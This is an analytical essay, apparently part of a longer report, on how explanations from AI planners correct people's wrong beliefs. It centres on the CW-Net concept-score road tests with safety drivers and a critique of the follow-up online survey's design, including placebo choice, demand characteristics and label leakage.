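Researchers who write planning software for robots treat a wrong belief as a difference between two models. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) calls the robot's model of its task M^R and the person's version M^H. Each model contains the starting situation, the goal and the possible actions, with each action's cost, requirements and effects. The robot's plan, π*, has the lowest total cost under M^R. If another plan has a lower total cost under M^H, the person will wonder why the robot chose π*.

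An explanation is then a set of corrections to M^H, taken from M^R, that makes the robot's plan look better to the person. The explanation is complete if π* becomes optimal in the corrected model, and the usual goal is to find the shortest complete explanation. The textbook *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) likewise defines an explanation as a model update after which the robot's best plan is also the best plan in the person's model.

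The 2017 paper illustrates this with Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before moving, or it may topple over. A person who doesn't know this sees no point in the tucking. The shortest complete explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. The plan now makes sense to the person, who still doesn't know that the torso has to be down or that tucking the arm also lowers it. If the person later learns only that the torso has to be down, the plan will look wrong again, because the person knows of no step that lowers it. A minimal explanation can therefore fail once the person learns another true fact. Chakraborti and colleagues also define a longer kind, the minimally monotonic explanation, which stays valid whatever other differences the person learns about.

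This approach can miss the driver's wrong belief about the cone. The driver already expects the car to stop there, so the two models agree on the decision and the shortest complete explanation is empty. The wrong belief shows up only if the models must also agree on another case, such as a cone on an otherwise clear road, where the driver predicts a stop but the car drives on. The shortest explanation that covers both cases has to remove the rule about cones and give another cause for the first stop. A designer therefore has to choose which decisions the models must agree on, and the one the driver has just watched may be the least useful.

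The evidence from users is limited but encouraging. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up with the same main title, used a mock search-and-rescue task in which rubble had made a map out of date. In the first of two studies, 22 people played the robot and justified their routes by marking corrections on a teammate's map. Most marked every difference by default, but when the researchers asked for as little information as possible, most gave the shortest complete explanation. Participants were surer that such corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added written remarks, some of which compared the route's cost with that of the alternatives.

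In the second study, 27 people judged whether the robot's routes were the best available. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 each time they requested an explanation. People who asked for an explanation mostly judged correctly afterwards. However, no group went without explanations, so it is unclear how much the corrections helped. The researchers also knew exactly what each participant believed, because they had supplied the outdated map.

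Someone has to find out what a real user believes. In *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, a survey of the field, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) note that much of the later work tries to relax the assumption that the user's mental model is known. They also report that people value some corrections more than others of the same length, so the shortest explanation is not always the best.

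*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the person's question to identify the wrong belief. The robot is an arm mounted on a wheelchair, for people with severe motor impairments. A user who asks why it cannot grasp the greenish cup reveals a belief that the robot has located such a cup. A language model identifies the object and the action in the question, then searches the robot's list of known objects, record of the current scene and list of possible actions until it finds the mismatch, which it reports to the user. The user can also object, for instance that a drawer is closed, and the software then corrects the robot's record. Similarly, a driver who asks "Why did you stop for the cone?" reveals the wrong belief that the car stopped for the cone.

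Besch and colleagues ran 40 test episodes three times each. The explanations were correct in every case of a missing object and in 79% of cases where an unmet condition kept the robot from acting. Some errors came from names. The robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA product name, which the language model sometimes interpreted as a bag. Adding a glossary raised the 79% to 92%. The results show that software can find the difference between two models, but they don't show that hearing about it changes what a person believes, because the researchers have not yet run a study with users.

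### Naming the mistake

Teachers have long faced the same problem with pupils who learn the right answer but keep the wrong idea. One remedy is the refutation text, which states the mistaken belief, says it is wrong and gives the correct account, often with reasons. Schroeder and Kucera's example starts with the common belief that the peregrine falcon is on the US list of endangered and threatened species. It then says this is untrue and that the last subspecies came off the list in 1999. An ordinary text would mention only the 1999 removal.

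If old beliefs stay in memory, it makes sense for an explanation to mention them. A reader who has the mistake and the correction in mind together can compare them, and is then more likely to recall the correction later. According to another theory, people give up an idea only once they are dissatisfied with it, and refuting the idea creates that dissatisfaction.

Schroeder and Kucera combined 44 comparisons of refutation texts with ordinary texts, covering 3,869 participants. They included only studies that gave the comparison group a text with the same general information, so the analysis isolates the effect of the refutation fairly well. The average effect was 0.41 standard deviations (Hedges' g). If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of a refutation text did better than about 66% of the comparison group. Correcting for studies that may have gone unpublished lowers the effect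 to 0.28, or about 61%. Refutation texts are often longer than ordinary ones, but the advantage was just as large (0.45) when the lengths differed by less than 10%.

The effect was moderate and varied a good deal, and in a few comparisons the refutation group did worse. Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues analysed a larger set of 71 articles in *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (2024) and also found a consistent advantage for refutation text. None of the 26 features of texts, readers and settings they examined made a clear difference to that advantage. Both analyses cover school and university subjects, so it is an open question whether the advantage carries over to a driver's beliefs about a car.

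A refutation for the driver might read: "You may think that the car stopped because of the cone. It also stops here when the cone is gone. The planner was responding as though a stopped vehicle were ahead." The middle sentence does the most to correct the belief. It is also the hardest to write honestly, because someone must first have removed the cone and driven past again. A score for "approaching stopped vehicle" cannot replace that test.

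Correcting a mistake that the person never made could also introduce it. A driver who had not thought about the cone might remember the cone and forget the denial. Researchers once worried a great deal about such backfire effects, but Danielson and colleagues report that later evidence suggests they are rare and small. A more serious limit is that correcting a single fact may leave the rest of a person's understanding unchanged. A driver could accept that this cone did not stop this car and still believe that the car stops for cones. Deeply rooted ideas may need longer, more interactive teaching.

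Danielson and colleagues also raise the concern that a test given before the text may itself bring the misconception to mind, which is part of what a refutation does. In one experiment designed to check this, taking a pretest did help, although refutation texts still worked better than ordinary ones. Similarly, asking drivers why the car stopped before showing them the concept screen may itself help correct their beliefs.

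### First impressions and rules that come to mind

People anchor on first impressions, so the order in which they see evidence affects what they believe. Order would not matter if they updated their beliefs exactly as the formula prescribes, because multiplying the same likelihoods in any order gives the same result. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems* (Nourani et al., 2021), participants used an AI that recognised activities in cooking videos to check whether cooks had followed kitchen rules. Participants who saw the AI's strengths first relied on it too much and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. A safety driver who has watched weeks of smooth driving before seeing the first concept label is in the same position as the participants who saw strengths first.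 This is a reason to show new drivers some failures early, along with enough successes to keep them from dismissing the system.

People also find some rules much easier to grasp than others. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) argue that people can predict an algorithm if and only if its rule is available, compact and aligned. An available rule is one that comes readily to mind, whether or not anyone has disclosed it. A compact rule is one that people can hold as a single idea. An aligned rule is one that the algorithm applies as the person would. The program's internal complexity should not matter.

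The researchers tested this on 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking political posts on social media. Each participant saw a feed ranked by one algorithm, practised with feedback, and then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. Participants were right 85% of the time for the five algorithms that met all three conditions, and 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, for the other 20. The five included a deep learning model that ranked posts by how toxic they were. The other 20 included an algorithm that ranked posts by the share of commas in their punctuation, a rule that is easy to compute but that almost nobody would think of.

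The hardest of the five algorithms to predict (80%) was still much easier than the easiest of the rest (62%). Part of this gap comes from the test's design, because the researchers themselves decided which algorithms met which conditions, and five of the 20 algorithms contained random noise, which nobody could have predicted perfectly. The study gives stronger evidence that the three conditions together make an algorithm predictable than that nothing else matters.

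Most people who failed had not found the rule. Participants whose description fully matched the algorithm predicted it correctly 97.5% of the time. This is encouraging for concept displays, because a label on a screen can supply an idea that would not have occurred to the driver. But Popowski and colleagues did not test whether telling participants the rule would have worked. Prediction is also an imperfect measure of understanding, since 8% of participants scored 80% or more with a description that had little or nothing to do with the real rule.

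CW-Net's labels are likely to fail on alignment. The label "approaching stopped vehicle" is compact, and it is available once it is on the screen. But a driver applies it by looking for a stopped vehicle, while the planner in the example behaves as though there is one on an empty road. The concept scores do not show what triggers this mistake, so a driver who accepts the label still cannot tell where the car will stop next.

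### What a bare concept display leaves out

A concept display names a cause but doesn't mention the driver's mistaken belief. If people correct wrong beliefs only by updating probabilities, this omission does no harm. The probabilities of the possible causes must add up to one, so anything that makes the phantom vehicle more likely makes the other causes less likely, even if no one mentions them. Research on refutation texts suggests that the omission does matter, because comparison groups that read the correct information without a refutation learned less on average than those who read the refutation texts.

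An experiment could settle which of these holds for drivers. One group would see only the concept label, and another would see the label and a sentence saying that the cone was not the cause. Both would then predict what the car does at cones in new places. If the two groups predict equally well, the label is enough. If the second group does better, a display that only names causes corrects less than it could. A third group would also watch the car stop in the same place without the cone, which would show how much that evidence adds to the sentence.

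Adding the missing refutation is harder in a real car, because the software has no information about what the driver believes. It could respond when the driver asks a question, as the wheelchair robot does, or use a list of mistakes that earlier drivers have made. Neither is practical in the seconds when a safety driver has to decide whether to brake. A short label is better suited to that moment, and the refutation can come in the debriefing after the drive, when there is time to ask the driver what they thought had happened.

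## What happened when a safety driver could see the car's concepts?

MIT and Motional put CW-Net's concept scores on a screen in a real test car and recorded how safety drivers reacted when the car did something unexpected. Kenny and colleagues describe three of these episodes in *Nature*. In each, the driver had a wrong or incomplete idea of why the car had stopped, and the screen suggested a different reason. The article mostly repeats the 2024 version but changes some details that affect how much the episodes prove.

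### The car and the people in it

Three people rode in the car. The safety driver drove manually between tests and switched on self-driving at the start of each one. A support engineer ran CW-Net and set the destinations, and a researcher directed the testing. The tests took place on what Kenny and colleagues (2024) called a closed course or private lot. The screen showed the concept percentages next to a map of the objects the car had detected and its planned path.

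The researchers chose an experimental planner partly because they wanted the car to do surprising things, since explanations are most useful then. Tomov describes the planner as an earlier version with "notable gaps". In simulation, it covered more than 93% of the distance a human expert did when following a lane, but only 74% when starting from a standstill.

The researchers set only a rough plan for each day. They asked drivers to think aloud before and after considering the concept scores, and to predict what the car would do if something about the situation were different. Where they could, they then ran a counterfactual test, changing one feature of the situation to see whether the car's behaviour changed.

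### Stuck near a pick-up zone

The car repeatedly stopped shortly before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone, and the driver thought the zone was the reason. The screen showed a high score for "close to another vehicle", and cars were parked next to the test car. The driver took over, moved the car farther from the parked cars and switched self-driving back on. The score fell and the car drove off.

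This counts against the driver's belief, because the zone was still there and the car moved anyway. It is weaker evidence that the parked cars were the cause. Driving the car to a new spot also changes its position relative to the zone and the lane, and switching self-driving off and on may affect a planner that has trouble starting from a standstill. A better test would have been to move the parked cars and leave the test car in place.

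The concept score is weaker evidence of why the car stopped than it seems, because this episode used the parallel variant of CW-Net, in which the scores don't influence the path. The researchers also compared the score with the car's speed across 5,545 data points from their tests, and found a threshold that accurately predicted when the car stopped and started in this episode. But the training labels defined "close" as within three metres of another vehicle, and a car that close is often moving slowly or parked. The score would therefore tend to be high at low speeds whatever the planner was responding to.

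That threshold also makes the screen hard to read. In a later study, the researchers counted the concept as active only above 94%. They took that figure from these tests, so a driver who saw 90% was seeing a score too low to count as active. The Rundown, citing the project's website, reports that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities.

The list of concepts also limited what the driver could learn. The model in this episode had eight: three for steering, two for speed, and one each for intersections, stopped vehicles and nearby vehicles. It had no concept for a pick-up zone, although the model in the cyclist tests had one. If the car really had stopped because of the zone, the screen could not have shown that, and it might still have shown a high score for the parked cars.

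### Braking beside a traffic cone

At another location, the car reliably stopped next to a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The score for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before the car stopped, although there was no vehicle ahead. This suggested that the planner was treating the scene like the training scenes with that label. When the team removed the cone and repeated the test, the car stopped in the same place.

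The researchers measured how similar the two runs were by comparing their speed curves and their concept-score curves. They stretched the curves in time so that matching moments lined up, then calculated the L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences), which is zero for identical curves. The speed curves were 1.6 apart, while random events were on average more than 200 apart. For the concept score, the 2024 version reports a distance of 1.12 and the *Nature* article reports 7.37. Both figures are small next to 200, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion. But random events are a weak baseline, since many of them probably involved no stop at all. Stops at other locations would have been a better comparison.

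Removing the cone is the best test in the three episodes because it checks the driver's belief without relying on the screen. A driver who believes that the cone stops the car should expect the car to drive on once the cone is gone. The car did not drive on, so the cone was not needed for the stop. A driver without CW-Net could have run the same test and learned the same thing.

However, the test doesn't establish that the planner was responding to a phantom vehicle. Anything else that stayed in place could have stopped the car both times, such as a map error or an object that the sensors had wrongly reported. The concept score rose again on the second run, which is consistent with a phantom vehicle, but a path that brakes to a stop may score high on this concept whatever caused the braking.

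A fourth episode shows that this is a practical problem. In a note near the end of the 2024 version, Kenny and colleagues mention another case of unexplained braking that involved the same concept. Further analysis traced the braking to a failure in the trajectory generator, which proposes the candidate paths that CW-Net scores. The concept had not caused it. If every proposed path involves braking, the car will brake whatever the concept scores are. The researchers left this case out of their results, though they remark that the explanation arguably led them to the fault. The *Nature* article doesn't mention the case.

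Removing a cone cannot show whether a faulty generator or a phantom vehicle made the car stop, because the car would stop in the same place either way. An engineer could find out by inspecting the candidate paths. The cone episode appears to have used the main variant of CW-Net, so the engineer could also replay the scene with the concept score lowered and see whether the car kept going.

In 2024, the researchers wrote that the removal confirmed the alternative explanation. The *Nature* article says only that the test supports it, and softens the claim about the pick-up zone in the same way. This wording fits the evidence better, although the article still says that the planner stopped because it incorrectly detected a stopped vehicle.

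The score may be useful to a driver even if its name is wrong. Across all the test drives, the car tended to slow down when the score rose above 0.5. A driver who learned only this pattern could prepare for the next stop, but a wrong name would still mislead them about the cause.

It's also unclear what changed the driver's mind. In the article, the driver got a new explanation from the screen, and then the cone was removed. In Tomov's account, the cone was removed first, and the driver then learned the truth from the screen. By the end, the driver had seen both the label and the car stopping without a cone, and seeing the car stop would probably have been enough to make the driver give up the old belief.

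### Stopping for a cyclist

The third episode was a planned test of whether the car would stop safely for a cyclist. The driver drove manually toward the cyclist and switched on self-driving at a speed that felt safe, which determined how fast the car went from there. The car stopped reliably, but the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1% in all the initial tests.

Over time, the driver noticed the low score and became more careful. In the first round, the driver took a running start from far back. In the second, they switched on self-driving from a standstill, closer to the cyclist.

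The researchers later worked out that the car's perception software had detected the cyclist, but nobody had configured the planner to take in information about cyclists, so only the emergency brake had prevented a collision. The 2024 version says more vaguely that "built-in rule-based systems" overruled the planner. The newer description gives the driver a stronger reason for caution, because a brake that acts only when a collision is imminent leaves less room for error than a planner that slows down early.

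MIT News credits the explanations with revealing that the planner was not properly configured for cyclists. In the article, the screen showed only a low score, and the later analysis found the cause. An engineer could also have found it without CW-Net, by checking the planner's list of inputs. The screen gave the team a reason to look, which was valuable because the car's behaviour gave them none.

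At the time, the low score was very weak evidence that the planner ignored cyclists, because the classifier recognised them so poorly. On the held-out driving data, it correctly flagged 42% of the scenes with a cyclist nearby. But its overall accuracy was 21%, and cyclist scenes were rare, so it must have flagged roughly 79% of the scenes without one. A low score was therefore more common with a cyclist nearby (58% of scenes) than without one (about 21%).

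The later analysis helps explain this record, since the classifier can detect little about cyclists in a planner that receives no information about them. Kenny and colleagues argue more generally that concepts with low accuracy are often particularly useful, because they can reveal what a planner has failed to learn. That was true in the cyclist's case. If only the classifier had been at fault, the driver would have slowed down for no reason, which does little harm on a test track. In everyday driving, repeated false warnings could teach people to ignore the screen.

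The team could have compared the scores on the same stretch of track with and without the cyclist. If the scores had been the same, the team would have known that the score contained no information about cyclists, but would still have needed to examine the planner to find out why.

This is the only one of the three episodes in which the driver changed how they drove, which is stronger evidence of a changed belief than agreeing with an explanation. It doesn't show that the driver could predict the car better, since the car stopped both before and after the change. The concept score also may not have caused the change. Someone who repeatedly drives at a cyclist might become more careful anyway. The screen's map also showed the objects the car had detected and its planned path, so the driver may have seen a path that ran into the cyclist. Comparing drivers who saw only the map with drivers who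 also saw the scores would isolate the effect of the scores.

### Few drivers and no comparison group

The *Nature* article doesn't report how many drivers took part, and it refers to "drivers" overall but "the driver" in each episode. The 2024 version mentions interviews with four safety drivers and one engineer, so the group was probably very small. The drivers were also professionals whose job is to watch for a car's mistakes. An ordinary owner might not have noticed a score that stayed near zero, especially when the car was stopping as it should.

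No driver faced the same situations without the concept scores, so we can't tell how often drivers would have found the right answer anyway. Experienced test drivers who see a car repeatedly stop at the same cone might well try moving the cone. A fair comparison would switch the scores off for half of the sessions and ask the driver for a prediction before each test. The researchers did record drivers' predictions, but the article describes the episodes as narratives and doesn't report how many predictions were right with and without the scores.

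The researcher in the car may also influence the driver. Someone who directs the tests and knows what the screen is for can unintentionally draw a driver's attention to it, for instance by asking about a score. Thinking aloud may also make drivers consider explanations they would otherwise have missed. Both could make the screen seem more effective than it would be for a driver alone.

The researchers concentrated on concepts that involve other road users and are easy to test, and they reported three cases in which the explanation helped. They don't say how many times the car behaved oddly while the screen showed nothing useful or pointed to the wrong cause, though the omitted fourth case suggests that this happened at least once. The episodes therefore show that concept scores can help a team find a planner's faults, but not how often they do.

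Later drives on public roads in Las Vegas did not fill these gaps. The planner was still experimental, so the driver drove by hand for safety while CW-Net ran in the background. The drives provided recordings for an online study, but they added no further cases of a driver using the screen to supervise a car that was driving itself.

The evidence better supports a more modest use, helping a test team decide what to check next. Eoin Kenny, the article's lead author, told MIT News that real-time information lets people test the system during deployment and could help engineers improve it. In two of the three episodes, the team saw a possible cause on the screen and then moved the car or the cone to test it. A driver in traffic can't do this and has to decide whether to trust the label before anyone has tested it.

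## If the explanation states the answer, what does agreement with it show?

Because the road tests involved so few drivers and had no comparison group, Kenny and colleagues also surveyed 120 people online, as they describe in the 2024 version. They wanted to know whether other people would change their minds as the safety drivers had, but they couldn't feasibly put that many people in the test car. The explanations had a large effect on participants' answers. But an explanation of why the car stopped also provides much of the answer to a question about why it stopped. A changed answer may therefore show only that the participant read and believed the explanation.

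### The survey

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. All were adults living in the United States who spoke English as their first language. Half were men and half were women, and they earned $12 an hour.

All participants watched real videos of the three road-test episodes, in which the car got stuck near parked vehicles, braked beside a traffic cone and stopped for a cyclist. With each video, one group read CW-Net's explanation. So that both groups read something, the control group read a placebo explanation, the uninformative statement that "the car learned to drive from human expert demonstrations". Both groups then saw the driver's original, wrong belief about the episode and rated their agreement with it from 1 to 7. A lower rating counted as a more accurate mental model.

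The group that read CW-Net's explanations gave an average rating of 3.37, and the control group gave 5.46. Cohen's d, the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of ratings within a group, was 1.58. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen member of the control group would agree more with the driver than a randomly chosen member of the explanation group would about 87% of the time.

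The effect was statistically significant in each episode, but its size varied.

| Episode | Driver's wrong belief | What the car's concept scores indicated | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked cars | The car stopped because of the pick-up zone | It was close to another vehicle | 0.83 |
| Traffic cone | The car stopped because of the cone | It was approaching a stopped vehicle | 1.04 |
| Cyclist | The car stopped because it had detected the cyclist | It had not detected the cyclist | 1.39 |

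The combined effect is larger than any of these three because averaging a person's ratings removes some of the random variation.

People who read the explanations also disagreed with one another much more than the control group did, with a standard deviation of 1.63 compared with 0.89. Their average rating was only a little below 4, the midpoint of the scale. If ratings in both groups follow a bell curve, about a third of the people who read the explanations still leaned towards the driver's belief, compared with about 95% of the control group. The explanations changed many people's ratings a lot but left a sizeable minority roughly where the control group was.

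### Why the researchers asked about the wrong belief

Kenny and colleagues did not ask participants how much they agreed with the driver's new, corrected belief. One of their two reasons is that using few measures guards against p-hacking (trying many analyses and reporting the ones that work). This reason is weak, because one extra question planned in advance adds little risk, and they did ask other questions in a closing survey that they left out of the paper.

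Their second reason is better. The explanations, they write, "essentially state this new mental model". Someone who has just read that the car detected a stopped vehicle ahead can agree that this is why it stopped simply by repeating the explanation. The researchers judged such a question too leading. They were trying to avoid label leakage, in which an explanation gives away the answer to the question used to test understanding.

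Participants can't answer the question about the wrong belief by simply repeating the explanation, because the explanation doesn't mention the cone. But they only need to take one more small step. People tend to look for one main cause of a stop so, as in the worked example of belief updating, someone who accepts that a stopped vehicle was the cause has a reason to doubt that the cone was, even if they know nothing else about the car. A participant could do well on all three questions, even without watching the videos, by disagreeing whenever the statement and the explanation gave different causes.

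The differences between the episodes fit this account. The effect was largest for the cyclist, where the low score nearly contradicts the driver's belief. It was smallest for the parked cars, where the two causes are easy to combine because cars park in pick-up zones. But three episodes are too few to establish a pattern, and they also differed in other ways.

It is also unclear whether the participants ever held the wrong beliefs. The safety driver blamed the cone, saw the screen and then changed their mind. Survey participants read the explanation first and saw the driver's belief afterwards. Some of them had probably blamed the cone while watching the video, but the researchers took no rating before the explanation, so nobody knows how many. The survey measured how people judge a claim after reading a competing one, which may be easier than giving up a belief of their own.

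The control group's average of 5.46 is not conclusive, because people can agree with a statement without having much of a belief about it. In *Measuring Misperceptions?*, Graham (2023) examined surveys on climate change, vaccine side effects and the COVID-19 death toll, and found that even people who reported being 100% certain of a falsehood often gave a different answer when asked again later. A belief about why a car stopped in a short video is unlikely to be firmer than those beliefs.

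### The fourth question

The survey also asked about the fourth episode from the road tests, in which CW-Net's explanation was "approaching stopped vehicle" but a faulty trajectory generator had caused the braking. Kenny and colleagues dropped this question from their results, but they report that the people who read the explanation agreed with the driver significantly less than the control group did, as in the other three episodes.

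The question therefore gave a favourable result for an explanation that named the wrong cause. Nothing in the materials would have helped participants tell a correct explanation from a mistaken one. They saw a car brake for no visible reason and read that it had detected a stopped vehicle, and they saw and read the same thing in the cone episode.

Their answers may still have been right in a narrow sense. If the driver had wrongly blamed, say, a shadow on the road, a participant who disagreed was correct. But that participant would have replaced one false belief with another, and the survey would have counted this as an improvement. A question about one wrong belief can show that a person no longer holds it, but not what they believe instead.

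The researchers don't give the size of the effect in the fourth episode. If it was much smaller than the 1.04 for the cone, participants may have had some doubt about the explanation. If it was about the same, the truth of the explanation probably made no difference to their answers.

The researchers left out the one question that would have shown how people respond to a wrong explanation. The published averages cover only episodes in which the researchers thought the explanation was right, whereas nobody filters out wrong explanations for a driver on the road. The omission did not make the survey look more successful, since the omitted result was in the researchers' favour, and they disclosed the omission and the reason for it.

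### What the control group read

Kenny and colleagues gave the control group a placebo sentence so that both groups would have a similar mental workload. They argue that the survey isolates the explanation's effect because the explanation was the only thing that differed between the groups. The comparison does show that reading CW-Net's explanation led to different answers than reading the placebo, but the two texts differed in more than one respect. CW-Net's explanation, which the researchers considered true, was about the particular stop and gave participants grounds for rejecting the driver's belief. The placebo was also true, but it was about how the car had been trained and offered no reason for the stop.

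Any of these differences could have produced the gap. If a third group had read, falsely, that the car stopped because low sun had blinded a sensor, they would have had an alternative to the cone, and their agreement with the driver might have fallen just as far. The alternative doesn't have to be visible in the video. In the cone episode, participants could see that there was no vehicle ahead, yet many evidently accepted that the car had detected one. The omitted fourth question comes closest to testing this, and its result suggests that a mistaken cause can also lower agreement with the driver.

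The placebo may not have been neutral either. Participants might expect a car that learned from expert human drivers to stop for the same reasons a human would, such as seeing a cyclist. Yang and colleagues found, with image labels, that people tend to assume an AI decides as they would. The placebo may have strengthened that assumption and raised agreement with the driver. No group rated the videos without reading anything, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

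As a hypothetical example, suppose that people who read nothing would have averaged 5.00, and people who read a false cause 3.60. Of the 2.09-point gap between the two real groups, 0.46 points would then come from the placebo raising agreement, 1.40 from naming any specific cause, and only 0.23 from naming the right one. If people who read a false cause had instead averaged 4.90, most of the gap would come from the content of CW-Net's explanation. The three published results are compatible with either possibility.

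### Cues about the expected answer

Participants in an experiment also try to work out what the researchers want. The classic account is Orne's *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962). Orne was looking for a task so pointless that people would refuse to do it. In one attempt, each participant was given about 2,000 sheets of random digits to add up, with 224 additions a sheet, and told to keep working until the experimenter came back. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, before the participants did. In another informal test, acquaintances who had agreed to do a favour typically replied "Why?" when asked for five push-ups, while those who had agreed to take part in an experiment typically replied "Where?"

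Orne concluded that people want to be a "good subject", which includes helping the experiment succeed, so they look for signs of what it is supposed to show. He called these signs the demand characteristics of the experiment. They include rumours about the study, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. For example, people who take the same test before and after a treatment will realise that the researchers expect a change.

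The survey avoided that cue, because each participant rated each episode only once and saw only one type of explanation. But a participant who reads that the car detected a stopped vehicle, and is then asked whether it stopped because of the cone, can easily guess that the researchers expect a "no". The placebo contains no such hint, so demand characteristics would lower the ratings in only one group, and comparing the groups can't remove that effect.

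Asking about the wrong belief may help less here than it seems to. Orne suspected that cues have the most influence when they convey the purpose of a study without making it obvious. When the purpose is obvious, people may try so hard to be honest that they end up biased the other way. By this reasoning, an obviously leading question about the correct belief might have made some participants wary, while the subtler question about the cone did not.

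Orne's work doesn't show that these participants were only being polite. His demonstrations used three or four people per group, and he was writing mainly about students who cared about science. People paid 12 dollars an hour to answer surveys on a website may care less about whether the study succeeds. Orne also thought that playing the good subject is largely unconscious, so a participant influenced in this way might sincerely report a changed belief. Researchers can check for this influence by asking participants afterwards what they thought the study was about, but Kenny and colleagues don't report doing so. In one of Orne's experiments, the expected effect appeared only in participants who could state the hypothesis.

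### Agreeing out of habit

Survey researchers also worry about a simpler bias, acquiescence, which *Survey quality and acquiescence bias* defines as a tendency to answer "true", "agree" or "yes" more often than "false", "disagree" or "no". Researchers measure it by giving some people a statement, such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump", and others its opposite. Without the bias, the share who accept the statement should equal the share who reject its opposite. In two surveys from 2025, the difference averaged about 12 percentage points among participants from one online panel and about 5 among those from a higher-quality panel.

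This bias supports the researchers' choice to ask about a false statement. If they had asked about the correct belief, people who agree with everything would have made the explanations look more convincing than they were. With a false statement, habitual agreement raised the ratings, while evidence for the explanations required low ones.

A tendency to agree may still have widened the gap between the groups. One theory is that people agree by default when they don't know the answer. The control group had no information about why the car stopped, so its members had more reason to do this. Part of their 5.46 would then reflect uncertainty rather than a belief about cones or cyclists. Any specific explanation, true or false, could have made the other group less likely to agree by default.

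The survey included a check that should have caught the most extreme cases. Participants watched the car drive straight ahead and rated a statement that it did so because it had detected the concept "left". Anyone who agreed with everything would presumably have failed, as would anyone who spent less than ten seconds on a question. The researchers excluded only one person. But that statement is plainly absurd, while the driver's beliefs were reasonable guesses, so a person can pass the check and still agree by default when a statement sounds plausible. *Survey quality and acquiescence bias* concludes that attention checks alone don't fully solve the problem of careless answers.

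### Manipulation check or outcome?

Psychologists distinguish manipulation checks from outcome measures, which are easy to confuse here. Suppose researchers want to know whether anxiety harms memory, so they show one group a frightening film. They may first measure whether the film made people anxious, which is the manipulation check, and then test their memory, which is the outcome. *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?* describes a manipulation check as a separate measure of whether the treatment produced the intended internal state. Finding only that the film made people anxious would not be evidence about memory.

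The survey's rating is a reasonable outcome measure for the claim that people accept CW-Net's explanations. For the claim that the explanations give people an accurate mental model, which they can use to anticipate what the car will do, the rating is closer to a manipulation check, because it shows that people took in the explanation. An outcome measure for that claim would test something people can do because they understand the car better, such as predict whether it will stop at the next cone.

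A successful check also doesn't show why the treatment worked. Fayant, Sigall and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Manipulation Checks*, point out that such checks can neither rule out nor confirm alternative explanations of an effect. In the survey, participants would give the same lower ratings whether they understood something about the planner, had read about another cause, or guessed what the researchers wanted.

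The rating is still useful. O'Keefe (2003), who studied persuasive messages, argues that researchers don't need manipulation checks if they define a message by its content, but that similar measures can usefully record a mediating state, a step between the message and its eventual effect. Accepting a concept-based explanation is such a step. If nobody believed CW-Net's labels, the labels could not improve anybody's predictions. But a person can accept that the car braked for a phantom vehicle and still be unable to predict where it will do so next.

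Asking the question may have changed what people thought. Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018), in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, warn that a check can act as an intervention and prompt thoughts people would not otherwise have had. CW-Net's explanation contains only the correction, but the researchers then showed participants the driver's mistake and asked for a judgement. This invited participants to compare the mistake with the correction, much as a refutation text does. A driver in a moving car gets no such prompt, so the survey may overestimate how well a concept label alone corrects a belief.

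The participants' task was also easier than the safety driver's because they read an explanation that the researchers had already picked out and put into words. The driver had to notice one changing percentage among several while watching the road.

### The case for the survey

Kenny and colleagues relied on the road tests, not the survey, to establish which belief was true. Removing the cone gave them good evidence against the driver's belief. The survey was meant only to show whether people other than a few professional drivers would accept the correction. On this view, it doesn't matter that participants could not check the explanation, because the researchers had already checked it.

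This is a sensible division of labour, and the narrower question could have had a different answer. People might have found "approaching stopped vehicle" baffling when the video showed an empty road, or trusted their own eyes over the car's output, and about a third of them may have done so. The survey is good evidence that most people who read a short concept label will believe it over a plausible alternative, at least when they are watching from home and someone asks them about it.

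The division works less well for the fourth episode, where the researchers found out only afterwards that the explanation was wrong. The road tests also did not fully check the explanation in the cone episode. Participants who rejected the cone were right, but those who adopted the phantom vehicle accepted a cause that the tests supported without confirming.

The 2024 version goes further, presenting the survey as confirming the statistical significance of the road results and concluding that the explanations "support mental model alignment across the population". But the significance test compares the ratings of two groups of online participants, so it can't fill the gaps in the road tests. The survey measured whether people adopt a belief when they are told it. Adopting the belief amounts to alignment only if the explanation is correct and the person can apply it to situations they haven't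 been told about.

According to MIT News, the researchers later went beyond agreement ratings, using larger online studies to test whether explanations help people predict what the car will do.

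## Which tests can separate understanding from repeating the explanation?

An explanation can give away the answer to a prediction question, even though predicting what a car will do seems harder to fake than agreeing with a statement about it. Suppose a participant watches a video of a car nearing a cone, sees "approaching stopped vehicle" on the screen, and has to say whether the car will stop. The words suggest that it will, so the participant can score well without having learned anything that would help when the explanation is not shown.

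This is the label leakage that the CW-Net researchers tried to keep out of their survey. In machine learning, a label is the category a model assigns to something, such as "positive" for a film review. An explanation leaks the label if a person can work out the model's answer from it without seeing the case. Researchers who work on language-processing models ran into this problem early because many of their explanations are sentences, and a sentence that justifies an answer usually contains that answer.

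### How researchers noticed the leak

At first, researchers mostly graded written explanations by how closely they resembled explanations that people had written. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a flaw in this method. If the correct answer is A and the model answers B, an explanation that argues for A will resemble the human one and score well, although it doesn't explain why the model chose B.

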